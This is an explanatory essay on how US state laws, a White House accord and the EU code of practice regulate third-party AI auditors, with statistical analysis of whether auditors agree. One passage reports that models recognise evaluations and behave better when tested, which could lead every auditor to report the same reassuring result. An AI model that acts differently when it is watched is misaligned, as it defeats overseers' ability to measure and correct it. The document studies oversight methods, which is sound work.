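# Whether third-party AI auditors can apply consistent standards without a mandated testing method

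## What do the new laws require of AI auditors, and what do they leave open?

A third-party AI auditor is a person or body outside an AI company that examines the company's systems or practices and reports a finding that others may rely on. Governments have only recently begun to regulate these auditors. In 2026, Illinois passed a law that requires the largest AI developers to hire one every year, California passed two laws on who may do this work and on what terms, and six US companies promised the White House that they would bring in outside auditors. None of these laws or promises lists the tests an auditor must run.

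Suppose a developer promises in its published safety plan not to release a model that could give expert-level help with a biological weapon unless certain safeguards are in place. The developer's own tests put its newest model below that threshold, and it releases the model. Two auditors from California's future register then separately examine whether the company's checks worked. Auditor A asks the released model four hundred written questions, once each, and gets a score close to the developer's. Auditor B obtains a version without the training that makes the model refuse dangerous requests, connects it to search tools, lets it attempt each task fifty times and has biologists grade the output. A reports that the company's checks work, while B reports that they missed a dangerous capability. Both audits are lawful. Each auditor has filed a description of its methods with the state, cited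 published standards and signed a report that lists the limits of the work.

This case is made up, and California doesn't have to open its register until 2029, but the law that would permit both audits has already been enacted. The statutes determine only how much room competent auditors have to disagree like this, and how often they would do so is an empirical question.

### Audits, evaluations and credentials

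An evaluation is one or more tests that measure what a model can do or tends to do, such as the share of hacking exercises it completes. An audit compares evidence with a standard that the company under examination (the auditee) is supposed to meet, and it ends in a finding. Evaluations can supply evidence for an audit, but an auditor can also work from documents, logs and interviews without testing the model.

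Audit criteria are the standards an auditor judges a company against, and they may come from a statute, a technical standard or the company's own published plan. The procedure is how the auditor gathers evidence, including which tests to run, how many times, on which version of the model, and with how much elicitation (the effort a tester makes to draw out what the model can do). Auditors A and B both take their criteria from the developer's plan but follow different procedures. A legislature can set the criteria and leave the procedure open, or it can also prescribe a procedure for all auditors, which would be a mandated methodology.

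A state can also regulate the auditor instead of the audit. Under registration, the state adds auditors to an official list, usually after they provide some information and promise to follow conduct rules. Designation is more demanding, because an authority must review a particular body and find it qualified. Under accreditation, a specialized body assesses the auditor's competence against a standard and reassesses it periodically. California has now enacted registration and designation. It does not require accreditation, but auditors who have it must list it when they register.

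### California's registry

California's AB 1405 became law on September 9, 2026. The enacted text, available on CalMatters' bill tracker (*AB 1405*, 2026), requires the state's Government Operations Agency to set up an AI Auditor Registry by January 1, 2029. From that day, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering. The term means an audit of the "internal controls, processes, or systems" that a company needs in order to comply with state law. It probably includes an audit of a frontier AI framework, the safety plan that California's 2025 frontier AI law requires large developers to publish, which sets out how they assess and limit catastrophic risks from their most capable models. It probably excludes a consultancy's published score for a chatbot's accuracy.

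To register, an auditor supplies contact details, the California laws under which it works, any certifications, a self-description of at most 500 words, and a standard operating procedure. The registration rules address method in the operating procedure, which must refer to whatever standards the auditor applies. The act mentions the International Organization for Standardization and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology among the possible sources. The procedure must also describe the basis for "any claims" the auditor makes about the accuracy, reliability or validity of its protocols (validity is whether a test measures what people take it to measure). An auditor who makes no such claims apparently doesn't have to describe any basis. Auditors may also redact trade secrets, which could include much of their method.

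The agency then publishes this information with a prominent notice that registration is not a state endorsement. Publishing the procedures is useful because a company or regulator could compare auditors' methods. But the act does not list a weak procedure as a ground for rejecting an applicant.

Once registered, auditors must follow "widely recognized industry standards appropriate to the system or model being audited", but only "to the extent appropriate standards are available". The auditor is the first to judge whether they are available, and there may be few. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), a staff analysis for a hearing on July 1, reprints a letter in which the California Chamber of Commerce and three technology trade groups called the AI auditing field "virtually non-existent" and short of standard audit procedures. They wrote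 to oppose AB 1405, so they had a reason to describe the field as immature, but the legislature's qualifier also allows for the possibility that appropriate standards are lacking.

The rules on reports probably do more for comparability than the standards clause does. An auditor must set out:

- the scope and objectives of the audit, the results, and the documentation needed to support them
- measures that would address each deficiency, where appropriate
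- whether the auditee has put its own internal safety standards into effect and kept to them
- anything within scope that the auditor did not assess, and any material gaps in evidence or access

Under that last item, Auditor A might have to disclose that it tested only the released version of the model, and a careful reader could then work out why A and B disagree. But the report goes to the auditee, and the act does not require the auditee to show it to anyone. The act also requires auditors to record what they could not see, but gives them no right of access to anything.

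Certified public accountants and accounting firms with a California license satisfy the act's independence rules by following their profession's own, chiefly the state accountancy law and the conduct code and attestation standards of the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. Their reports satisfy the act in the same way, as long as they cover the subject matter it requires. If the agency determines that an accountant has broken the rules, it notifies the California Board of Accountancy, which investigates under its own procedures. A single registry will therefore list auditors who follow two different sets of rules, and a company could hire either kind for the same job.

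For everyone else, enforcement starts when someone reports a violation. The agency may then investigate, and it may remove an auditor from the registry after giving notice and a chance to correct the violation. The act doesn't provide for routine inspections or for re-examining a sample of audits, so a complaint about A would most likely have to come from the auditee, which is pleased with A, or from A's own staff, whom the act protects against retaliation. The agency has a general power to make regulations and a specific power to add professional standards on independence, objectivity, integrity, competence and conduct. The specific power doesn't mention testing procedure, and it is arguable whether the general power covers it.

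### California's designated experts

SB 813, which became law on the same day, creates a higher status for AI auditors. An auditor that the agency designates as expert becomes an independent verification organization (IVO). According to the enacted text in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), the agency has until January 1, 2028 to write the application requirements, the criteria for designation and the procedures for suspending or ending it.

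Applicants must submit the "benchmarks, technologies, metrics, and methodologies" that they propose to use. Unlike with the registry, an official looks at the methods before granting the status and could presumably refuse it. But the act defines the relevant expertise as skill in assessing an AI system's risks and "identifying the metrics and methodologies that form the basis for that assessment", so the state certifies that a body is good at choosing methods. Two IVOs could propose quite different benchmarks, impress the agency equally, and then disagree about the same model while both hold the state's designation.

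Some of the act's provisions encourage consistency. When the agency drafts its criteria, it must consider existing standards and best practices and convene working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. It must also align its procedures and criteria with existing audit frameworks, as far as practicable, "to promote consistency, comparability, and reliability across regulatory and industry frameworks". Neither California act comes closer to naming agreement among auditors as a goal, and this requirement covers the agency's criteria for choosing IVOs, not the tests they run. Each IVO must also send the agency and the legislature an annual report summarizing its standards and methodologies, again subject to redaction. The act sets no term after which an IVO must requalify.

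The act expressly does not require developers to get an audit or hire an IVO as a condition of developing or operating AI in California. An audit gives a developer a modest benefit. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit done to a standard identified under the act is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case.

In the drafts of SB 813 that CalMatters displays, the first AI version would have had the Attorney General designate private bodies, for renewable three-year periods, to certify models as acceptably safe. Certification would have given developers a defense in injury suits, which a later draft weakened to a rebuttable presumption that they had taken reasonable care. By June 2026 the bill proposed a seven-member California Artificial Intelligence Standards and Safety Commission, whose first task would be to "develop standards for the assessment of AI systems and models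 by AI auditors".

The commission's standards would have had two tiers. The minimum compliance standard would have given auditors criteria for deciding whether a system met state law's requirements for safety, efficacy, reliability and security. IVOs, which the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described as "effectively super-auditors", would have used the advanced safety standard to assess systems that went well beyond the minimum. The commission could have run voluntary pilot programs to test how well its standards worked. Failure to follow the standards would have counted toward an auditor's suspension.

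Between the July hearing and September 9, the legislators removed the commission, both tiers and the pilots. The Chamber of Commerce had objected that seven people could not master so many fields, but the drafts don't include a reason for the change. A less conspicuous change, to the definition of a covered audit, may matter as much. In the commission version, a covered audit was an assessment of an AI system against one of the state's standards. A later draft made it an audit of whether the system meets minimum legal requirements, and the enacted version made it an audit of the company's internal controls. An auditor can examine controls largely by reading documents, but it is hard to establish whether a model is safe without running it.

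California's plan would have given an official body the job of writing common standards for AI auditors, and no such body exists now. The plan would not necessarily have mandated a testing method, however. The tiers consisted of criteria, and the commission would have decided how far to specify test procedures. One supporter, the philanthropic investor Omidyar Network, described the plan in its letter to the committee as a system in which the state sets outcomes and independent experts verify them. Under that description, every expert could use a different test.

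California lawmakers had also dropped the duty to be audited. According to the committee's analysis, earlier versions of SB 53, the 2025 frontier AI law, and SB 243, a 2025 law on companion chatbots, included independent audit clauses. Both passed without them. As of July 1, 2026, California had enacted no AI audit requirement.

### Illinois: a duty to be audited

Illinois took nearly the opposite approach. SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, requires audits but contains little about auditors. The Senate passed it 52 to 5 and the House 110 to 0, according to LegiScan's bill-tracking page, *IL SB0315* (2026). Governor JB Pritzker signed it on July 6, 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, a briefing from the law firm Skadden (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), describes Illinois as the third state, after California and New York, to impose safety and transparency duties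 on large AI developers, and the first to require an annual independent audit.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires large frontier developers to retain a third party every year to audit their compliance with Section 10 of the act. A large frontier developer is a company that trains a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations and that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. The requirement starts on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after a company first qualifies, whichever is later.

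Section 10 only partly defines the audit criteria. It requires the developer to write, publish and follow a frontier AI framework on ten topics, including thresholds for dangerous capabilities, mitigations, the security of unreleased model weights and the risks of using models inside the company. The developer decides where the thresholds lie and what the mitigations are. Two auditors of the same company therefore work from the same framework, but each company has its own, so clean reports on two companies would not mean that they are equally safe.

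The act has one sentence on audit procedure, which requires the third party to "conduct audits consistent with generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". It defines "catastrophic risk" and "frontier model" at some length, but not this phrase. Accountants use "generally accepted auditing standards" to name the rules their profession developed for auditing financial statements. If the legislature meant those rules, they would cover planning, evidence and documentation, but not how often to sample a model's answers or whether to strip out its refusals first. If it meant standards that AI auditors generally accept, somebody has to show that such standards exist. An auditor could defend either reading, and the two lead to different work. "Best practices" is even less specific.

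The auditor has to decide how to check each item, such as the developer's promise to assess each new model against its biological weapons threshold. One auditor might confirm from dated records that the assessment took place and that the right executive signed it. Another might rerun part of the assessment to check the result. The act entitles auditors to "all materials reasonably necessary" for their obligations, including unredacted versions of everything the developer publishes under the act, but it does not mention access to the model itself. What is necessary depends on the procedure the auditor has already chosen, so an auditor who plans a limited check can insist on relatively little material. The developer may also restrict note taking and copying and require auditors to work on its premises.

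Auditors must also use judgment to reach their finding, because the report must describe whether the developer has "substantially complied" and explain any "material deviations", but the act sets no threshold for either. The report must also include a detailed assessment of internal controls, a list of the people involved, how conflicts of interest were handled, the methodology, the nature of the information reviewed, and the lead auditor's signature. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report, and to send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and the Attorney General. This is an advantage over AB 1405 because outsiders in Illinois will be able to see how an auditor worked, as far as the redactions allow.

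An auditor must have "demonstrated competence", including experience employing or contracting with people with technical expertise in frontier model safety. Neither the auditor nor the developer may hold a financial interest in the other. The developer may pay the auditor, but neither the payment nor its size may depend on the results. No official verifies an auditor's competence in advance, and Illinois has no register, so in practice the developer decides who is competent when it hires one.

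Penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, and only the Attorney General can sue for them. They apply to a developer that skips the audit or fails to comply with its own framework, so a reported deviation could lead to an expensive case. If Auditor A did the audit, the same company might never hear from the state. The act sets no penalty for an auditor who does the work badly.

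### The White House accord, other proposals and the EU code

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is looser than any of these statutes. President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and NVIDIA signed the two-page document on September 29, 2026. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers: internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment, an internal team that checks those controls, an independent external auditor or evaluator who assesses whether they work, and an independent board committee that receives everyone's reports. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized part of the message to the companies as "police yourselves". The accord is voluntary and creates no regulatory requirements, although Trump called it morally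 binding.

"Auditor or evaluator" would cover both an accounting firm that reviews sign-off procedures and a laboratory that attacks the model, though their work differs a good deal. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the accord leaves open who qualifies, what independence requires and how to handle conflicts of interest, so two developers could keep the same promise with assessments of "vastly different levels of rigor and objectivity". Desai runs a firm that sells accredited AI assurance and would gain from stricter rules on who qualifies, but the observation about the text is correct.

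The companies also agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices, so the accord could still produce common procedures. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reported on December 6 that the companies had agreed to hire external safety auditors by December 31 and had set dates in January for control standards and board reviews. If those dates hold, the companies will hire the auditors before the control standards exist.

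The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) surveys further plans from state and federal lawmakers, the executive branch and industry. Virginia's HB 797 is one example of a state bill. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a discussion draft of a Great American AI Act, which the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection summarizes. Under the draft, a federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation would license IVOs, set their qualifications and "standards of practice", review their audit results and discipline those that fell short. Large frontier developers would have to retain an IVO twice a year. Depending on what the standards of practice contained, the center could make auditors' procedures much more consistent than either state has tried to.

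The European Commission published the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but a company that signs can use the code to show that it complies with the EU's AI Act. Signatories agree to have independent external evaluators test any model that poses systemic risks, unless the model is similar in safety to one already assessed or a proper search finds no qualified evaluator. Qualified evaluators have expertise in the risk at hand, experience in testing models and adequate information security. The code does not specify which tests to run, but it sets a level of effort by requiring evaluations to be scientifically rigorous and to use state-of-the-art elicitation. Auditor A's single pass through four hundred questions would have trouble meeting that standard, so of all these texts the code comes closest to narrowing the gap between A and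 B.

| | California AB 1405 | California SB 813 | Illinois SB 315 | White House accord | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Who may audit** | Anyone who registers and has competent staff | Auditors that the agency designates as expert | Anyone with "demonstrated competence"; the developer chooses | An external auditor or evaluator; no stated qualifications | Evaluators with expertise in the risk, testing experience and information security |
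| **Independence** | No interest that would impair objectivity; no auditing of one's own work | No dependence on the assessed party; no pay tied to results | No financial interest on either side; no pay tied to results | Required, without a definition | Required |
| **Criteria** | State law, plus the auditee's own safety standards within scope | None set by the state for AI systems | Section 10 and the developer's own framework | Whether the company's controls work | Systemic risks, against the developer's own risk tiers |
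| **Procedure** | The auditor's own, on file; "widely recognized" standards where available | The applicant's own proposal, which the agency considers | "Generally accepted auditing standards and best practices" | None | Rigorous tests with state-of-the-art elicitation; no list of tests |
| **Report** | Scope, results, remedies and limits; goes to the auditee | Yearly summary of methods for the agency and legislature | Compliance, deviations, controls and methodology; redacted copy public | Goes to a board committee | The developer reports to the EU's AI Office |
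| **Oversight of auditors** | Investigation after complaints; removal from the registry | Suspension or loss of designation | None | None | None specific to evaluators |
| **Left to the auditor** | Which standards apply, which tests to run, how hard to press the model | Benchmarks, metrics and methods | Whether to test the model at all; what counts as substantial compliance | Nearly everything | Which tests to run and how to interpret them |

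## When do two auditors count as consistent?

Auditors A and B came to opposite findings because they ran different tests. Two auditors can also part ways before either has tested anything, or after both have the same number in front of them. ISO's *Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2026), a general standard for audits of how organizations run themselves, has terms for several of these points, including the scope (the extent and boundaries of the audit) and the conclusion (the outcome of the whole audit). With the steps that matter for testing a model added, there are six levels at which auditors can differ:

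- Scope: one auditor examines only the released model, while another includes the version that staff use inside the company.
- Criteria: one judges a safeguard against the developer's own plan, while another also applies an outside standard.
- Procedure: the two run different tests, as A and B did.
- Measurement: both run the same test and get different numbers, because they drew different questions or graded similar answers differently.
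- Pass mark: both get the same number, and only one considers it acceptable.
- Overall opinion: both find the same two departures from the plan, and only one concludes that the developer "substantially complied".

Auditors who use very different tests may still both pass a model, while two who use the same test and measure 1.9% and 2.1% will reach opposite verdicts if the pass mark is 2%. In *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (2026), two assessors who scored security controls from 0 to 3 gave identical scores in 60% of 30 cases and were within one level of each other in 96.7%. That is decent agreement for a general picture of a company's security. It would be much less reassuring if a score of 2 passed and a score of 1 failed, because a one-level difference could then change the verdict.

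ISO's stated aim is for auditors who work independently to "reach similar conclusions in similar circumstances". This leaves open how much the auditors should have in common beforehand, which affects what a claim of consistency means. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for how outsiders should audit the leading developers, suggests inter-rater reliability as one measure of audit quality, meaning whether auditors reach similar conclusions "given the same evidence". Such a study would detect disagreement about pass marks and overall opinions, but it would miss the gap between A and B because they never had the same evidence.

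Brundage and colleagues also suggest that an oversight body could have a separate auditor redo an audit with equivalent access. This could expose the gap, but only if the second auditor chose its own procedure. A second auditor who followed A's notes step by step would probably get the same result, which would confirm that A did the work properly but give little evidence of whether another competent auditor would have done the same work.

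### Repeatability, reproducibility and validity

Measurement scientists distinguish how much one tester's results vary (repeatability) from how much results vary between testers (reproducibility). JCGM's *[VIM3] 2.20 repeatability condition of measurement*, an entry in the international vocabulary of metrology, covers repeated measurements over a short time with the same procedure, operators, measuring system, operating conditions and location. An auditor's results are repeatable if the same test gives the same result on Friday as on Monday. Reproducibility concerns measurements by different operators, in different places, with different measuring systems.

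AI tests can fail at repeatability because the models being tested, and the models many testers use as graders, generate their answers partly at random. *Beyond Leaderboards* (2026) reports an automated judge whose verdict changed on 16.2% of repeated items, even at the setting meant to minimize randomness. This variation also limits reproducibility, because any comparison between auditors includes the variation in each auditor's results.

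According to a note in the JCGM vocabulary, the measuring systems in a reproducibility study may follow different procedures. So "reproducible" can describe results from two laboratories that ran an identical test, or from two that each designed their own. Agreement is much easier to achieve with an identical test, but a regulator can't infer from it what will happen under a law that lets auditors choose their methods. To avoid this ambiguity, people following the vocabulary should specify, as far as practical, which conditions they changed and which they held constant, and AI auditors could do the same.

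A test can be repeatable and reproducible without being valid. Auditor A's four hundred written questions might give every auditor the same score every time but measure how well a model recalls textbooks, while the developer's threshold concerns practical help with a weapon. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) would call this weak construct validity, a failure to measure the intended concept. It lists two other weaknesses of current AI benchmarks and audits. Scores may reflect quirks of test-taking instead of real ability (weak internal validity), and results may not carry over to real use (weak external validity).

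*Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables* (Shankar and Bangdiwala, 2014) distinguishes validity, which is measured by comparing a medical rater with a gold standard, from reliability, which is measured by comparing one rater with another. A radiologist's reading can often be checked against a later biopsy. Many of the dangers in a frontier AI framework have no comparable check, short of someone attempting the attack, so studies that compare AI auditors will mostly measure reliability.

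### Why auditors can agree and all be wrong

Bias is error that auditors share, and noise is unwanted variation among their judgments. Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein illustrate the difference in *Noise and the Two Kinds of Error* with teams at a shooting range. One team's shots cluster tightly around the bull's-eye. Another team's shots land close together but off target, so an observer could predict roughly where its next shot will go.

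The two kinds of error add up in a simple way, which the psychologist Daniel Kahneman described to Nesterak, in *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About ‘Noise’*:

mean squared error = bias² + noise²

Suppose a model gives harmful answers to 6% of dangerous prompts, and three auditors report 2%, 4% and 6%. Their average is 4%, so the bias is −2 points and its square is 4. The reports differ from that average by 2, 0 and 2 points, and the mean of the squared differences is about 2.7. Adding the squared bias gives about 6.7, which is also the average of the auditors' squared errors (16, 4 and 0).

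Now suppose that a regulator requires all three auditors to use the method that gave 2%. They now agree, so the noise disappears, but the mean squared error rises from 6.7 to 16. Had the regulator picked the method that gave 6%, the error would have fallen to zero. Either mandate makes the auditors more consistent, but whether it makes them more accurate depends on the method.

Comparing auditors with each other reveals only noise, the variation in their judgments. Kahneman recommends that organizations run a "noise audit", in which people who do the same job judge the same realistic case separately. Noise is fairly easy to measure this way because the organizer only has to compare the judgments and doesn't need to know the correct answer. For the same reason, a regulator could run such an exercise, see excellent agreement, and not realize that every auditor was wrong in the same direction.

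AI models themselves can cause such a shared error. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (2026) quotes that year's International AI Safety Report as concluding that models now distinguish evaluations from real deployment and change their behavior accordingly. If a model behaves well whenever it recognizes a test, ten auditors using ten different but recognizable tests could all report the same reassuring result.

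Noise also has several sources, which need different remedies. *How noisy is your company*, in strategy+business, lists three types from Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein's book on noise. Level noise is a difference in average severity, as when one judge generally gives longer sentences than another. Pattern noise is a difference in how people respond to particular cases. Occasion noise is one person's variation from day to day, which for an auditor is poor repeatability.

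A regulator should probably worry most about level noise, which is variation in how strict auditors are on average. In *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026), three AI models checked 300 solutions to science problems for illegitimate shortcuts. Two each flagged about 26%, and the third flagged 46%. If human auditors differed this much in strictness, companies could identify and hire the lenient ones. Random variation from day to day is harder to exploit because nobody knows in advance which companies will benefit.

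### Measuring agreement with kappa

The obvious way to measure agreement is to count how often two auditors reach the same verdict, but the count can mislead when most systems pass. Suppose that two auditors examine the same 100 systems. Each passes 90, and they agree on 90:

| | Second auditor passes | Second auditor fails |
|---|---|---|
| **First auditor passes** | 85 | 5 |
| **First auditor fails** | 5 | 5 |

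Two auditors who passed 90% of systems at random, without looking at any, would also agree often. They would both pass 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the systems and both fail 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%, so chance alone would produce agreement on 82%. Cohen's kappa, the most common statistic for this purpose, measures how far the auditors got beyond that:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.44

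A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than would be expected by chance. These auditors had a kappa slightly below 0.5.

The reason, as the table shows, is that at least one auditor failed 15 of the systems, but both failed only 5. *Clinicians are right not to like Cohen's κ* (de Vet, Mokkink and colleagues, 2013) recommends reporting agreement separately for positive and negative verdicts. Agreement on failures is twice the number of systems that both auditors failed, divided by the total number of fail verdicts: 10 out of 20, or 50%. The same calculation for passes gives 94%. A company that fails with one of these auditors would therefore have an even chance of passing with the other.

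Shankar and Bangdiwala include a worse case, also with 90% agreement, in which each rater rejects five items but the two never reject the same one. Kappa is then about −0.05, slightly below chance. If the items were AI systems, the auditors could truthfully report 90% agreement without ever agreeing to reject a system.

Kappa's main problem is that it depends on the mix of cases. If the two auditors had each failed 50 of the 100 systems and still agreed on 90, chance agreement would be 50% and kappa would be 0.80, nearly twice as high as before, even though they disagreed just as often. So a kappa from a group of mostly safe systems is not comparable with one from a mixed group. Critics also object that the formula assumes raters guess at random, which real raters don't do. *Interrater Reliability Estimation via Maximum Likelihood for Gwet’s Chance Agreement Model* describes kappa as overly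 conservative for this reason and says it tends to understate agreement on rare categories.

Shankar and Bangdiwala prefer the B-statistic, which is 0.88 for the table above. For audits, this seems like the wrong kind of reassurance. The figure is high because the auditors agree on so many passes, but a regulator needs to know what happens to the systems that ought to fail. The agreement on failures is more informative but imprecise, because it is based on only 15 systems. De Vet and colleagues consider the full table the most informative, and its four counts take little space to publish.

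### Disagreement from luck and disagreement from method

Even auditors with identical methods will sometimes disagree. Suppose a regulator passes a model if fewer than 2% of its answers to dangerous prompts are harmful. Each auditor draws 200 prompts at random from the same large pool, tries each one once and grades every answer correctly. Four harmful answers would be exactly 2%, so the model passes with three or fewer.

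If the model's true rate is 2%, it should narrowly fail. An auditor will find four harmful answers on average, but the binomial distribution gives a 43% chance of finding three or fewer and passing the model. Two auditors will therefore reach opposite verdicts 2 × 0.43 × 0.57 ≈ 49% of the time. If the true rate is 1%, well within the limit, each auditor passes the model about 86% of the time, and they disagree about 24% of the time. The regulator in this example has already mandated everything it could about the test except the number of prompts.

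A larger sample removes most of this disagreement. With 1,000 prompts each, two auditors of the 1% model would disagree less than 1% of the time. However, auditors need many more prompts when a model's true rate is close to the pass mark. For a model with a true rate of 1.8%, each auditor would need roughly 18,000 prompts to bring disagreement down to about 5%. At exactly 2%, no sample is large enough, because about half of all samples will fall on each side of the pass mark whatever their size.

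The second auditor might instead try each prompt ten times and count the prompt as a failure if any answer is harmful. If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of producing a harmful answer, the chance that a prompt fails is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 9.6%. With 200 prompts, this auditor expects about 19 failures and will almost never pass the model. The first auditor, who still tries each prompt once, passes it 86% of the time, so the two disagree in about 86% of cases.

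A larger sample makes this disagreement worse. With 1,000 prompts each, the first auditor almost always passes the model and the second almost always fails it, because the first is estimating more precisely how often an answer is harmful, and the second how often a user who tries ten times gets at least one harmful answer. "Fewer than 2%" could refer to either. The gap comes from combining the extra attempts with a different way of counting failures. If the second auditor had measured the share of all its answers that were harmful, it would have expected 1%, like the first. So a regulator who wanted the two to agree would have to specify what counts as a failure as well as how many attempts to make.

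The 9.6% figure is an upper limit, because real failures may cluster in certain prompts. In *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling*, Broadwater (2026) also treated repeated attempts as independent, but estimated a separate failure rate for each prompt and found that the rates varied substantially. If one prompt in a hundred always produced a harmful answer and the rest never did, 1% of prompts would fail whether the auditor tried each one once or ten times. If one prompt in ten produced a harmful answer 10% of the time and the rest never did, the average would still be 1% per attempt, but about 6.5% of prompts would fail within ten attempts, and the second auditor would still fail the model. An auditor who tries each prompt only once can't tell these situations apart.

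### Which disagreements should concern a regulator?

Regulators act on findings, so differences between auditors matter little to them if the findings stay the same. If one auditor uses written questions, another uses laboratory tasks, and both place a model far below the danger threshold, the difference in method helps, because the two methods are less likely to share a flaw. Differences in scope are also mostly harmless if each report states its scope clearly and nobody reads a narrow audit as a broad one.

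Disagreement about pass marks and overall opinions is harder to excuse. Both auditors have the same facts, so nobody learns anything about the model from the disagreement, and the company's result depends on whom it hired. This is also the easiest kind of disagreement for a regulator to reduce without mandating a testing method. Illinois, for example, could define "substantially complied" and leave every choice of test to the auditor.

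Auditors can address differences caused by sampling luck by testing more prompts and reporting a margin of error. An auditor who finds three harmful answers in 200 prompts has weak evidence that the rate of harmful answers is below 2%, and readers can't see that if the report gives only a "pass".

Differences in procedure are the difficult case because they can be valuable. Auditor B found a capability that A missed. If a regulator had made B follow A's procedure, the two would have agreed, but both would have missed the capability. Kahneman told Nesterak that when people with different expertise each judge part of a problem, they should not all think alike. Brundage and colleagues similarly want auditors to follow a standard process but choose their own methods. They also warn that if standards are too flexible, companies may shop for a favorable opinion.

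The benefit depends on somebody seeing both results. Under the Illinois law, each developer needs only one auditor a year. A developer that hired A would publish a clean report, and the state would have no second report, based on B's better method, to compare it with.

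## How much do experts differ when each chooses the method?

Scientists have often studied what happens when several competent parties get the same question and each decides how to answer it, as AI auditors will. In "many-analysts" studies, the organizers give everyone the same data and compare the answers.

### Same data, different answers

In *Many analysts, one data set* (Silberzahn, Uhlmann and colleagues, 2018), 29 teams examined whether soccer referees are more likely to give red cards to dark-skinned players than to light-skinned ones. Each team chose its own statistical model and which other factors to adjust for, such as a player's position. The teams used 21 different combinations of these factors.

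The teams reported their results as odds ratios. A ratio of 1 means that skin tone makes no difference, and 2 means that the odds of a red card are twice as high for players with dark skin. The estimates ran from 0.89 to 2.93, with a median of 1.31. Twenty teams found a statistically significant effect and nine did not, so two teams picked at random would have had a 44% chance of disagreeing about whether the effect was significant.

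Silberzahn and colleagues found that the analysts' expertise, their prior beliefs, and peer ratings of the quality of each analysis did not readily explain the spread in results. A regulator who had admitted only the most expert teams would probably still have seen much of the disagreement. That is a bad sign for California's SB 813, under which the state will select expert auditors and let them propose their own methods.

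Brain imaging leaves analysts even more to decide. In 2020, Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues gave 70 teams the brain scans of 108 people who had performed a task about risky decisions. According to *Statistical inference for same data meta-analysis in neuroimaging multiverse analyzes*, which reuses the results, teams could start from the raw scans or from a version the organizers had processed. Each team then answered nine yes-or-no questions about whether activity in a certain brain region was significantly related to some feature of the task.

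These answers resemble audit findings more than odds ratios do, but the teams' conclusions still varied substantially. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), a review of statistical practice, reports that team expertise did not explain the variation. In *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis* (2022), Breznau, Auer and colleagues had 73 teams study one question about immigration policy. The review reports that expertise did not explain the variation in that study either.

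The organizers of such studies may have picked questions that they expected to divide people. Aczel, Szaszi and Clelland (2026), in *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences*, reduced this problem by drawing a stratified random sample of 100 published studies and having at least five analysts recheck one claim from each. The analysts matched the original conclusion more often than the original effect size. Only 34% of the reanalyses gave the same effect size, within a narrow tolerance, but 74% reached the same conclusion. Another 24% found no effect or were inconclusive, and 2% found the opposite effect.

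This is more encouraging for auditing, but the analysts had seen the published study, which may have pulled them toward its answer. And all the analysts of a claim backed the original conclusion in only about a third of cases. That share was nearly half for claims from experiments and under a third for claims from observational data, possibly because experiments leave analysts less to decide. Self-rated expertise again made no visible difference, although most analysts rated themselves highly.

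Auditors who hand the analysis to AI will face the same problem. In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (2026), AI agents testing the same hypothesis on the same dataset also chose different but defensible methods. Because such analyses cost little to run, an auditor could run a hundred and report only the one the client likes best, though an honest auditor could publish the whole range of results.

### When organizers prescribed the method

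Some of the spread may come from vague questions. "More likely to give red cards" could refer to the overall difference between two groups of players or to the difference between otherwise similar players. Teams that read the phrase differently should get different answers. Kummerfeld and Jones (2023), in *One data set, many analysts*, also attribute part of the variation in these studies to avoidable pitfalls.

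Huntington-Klein and Portner (2025), in *The Sources of Researcher Variation in Economics*, tested whether tighter instructions would reduce differences between researchers' results. They had 146 teams estimate how far DACA, a US program that lets some immigrants who arrived as children stay and work, changed eligible people's chances of working full-time. Every team did this three times. In the first round, the teams chose almost everything themselves. In the second, the organizers specified which groups of people to compare, and in the third they also supplied a cleaned dataset.

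| | Free choice | Prescribed comparison | Prescribed comparison and cleaned data |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Spread of the middle half of estimates** | 3.1 percentage points | 4.0 points | 2.4 points |
| **Spread of the middle half of sample sizes** | 295,187 | 29,144 | Almost zero |
| **Teams that found a statistically significant effect** | 78% | 60% | 64% |

Prescribing the comparison brought the sample sizes much closer together, but the estimates moved slightly further apart. The organizers attribute this largely to teams that didn't follow the instructions. Only 20% to 25% of teams applied the definition of the eligible group exactly. Some of the mistakes were small, such as including people who arrived at age 16 when only those who arrived before 16 were eligible. Teams that applied the definition exactly were more likely to get the results most teams got in the third round.

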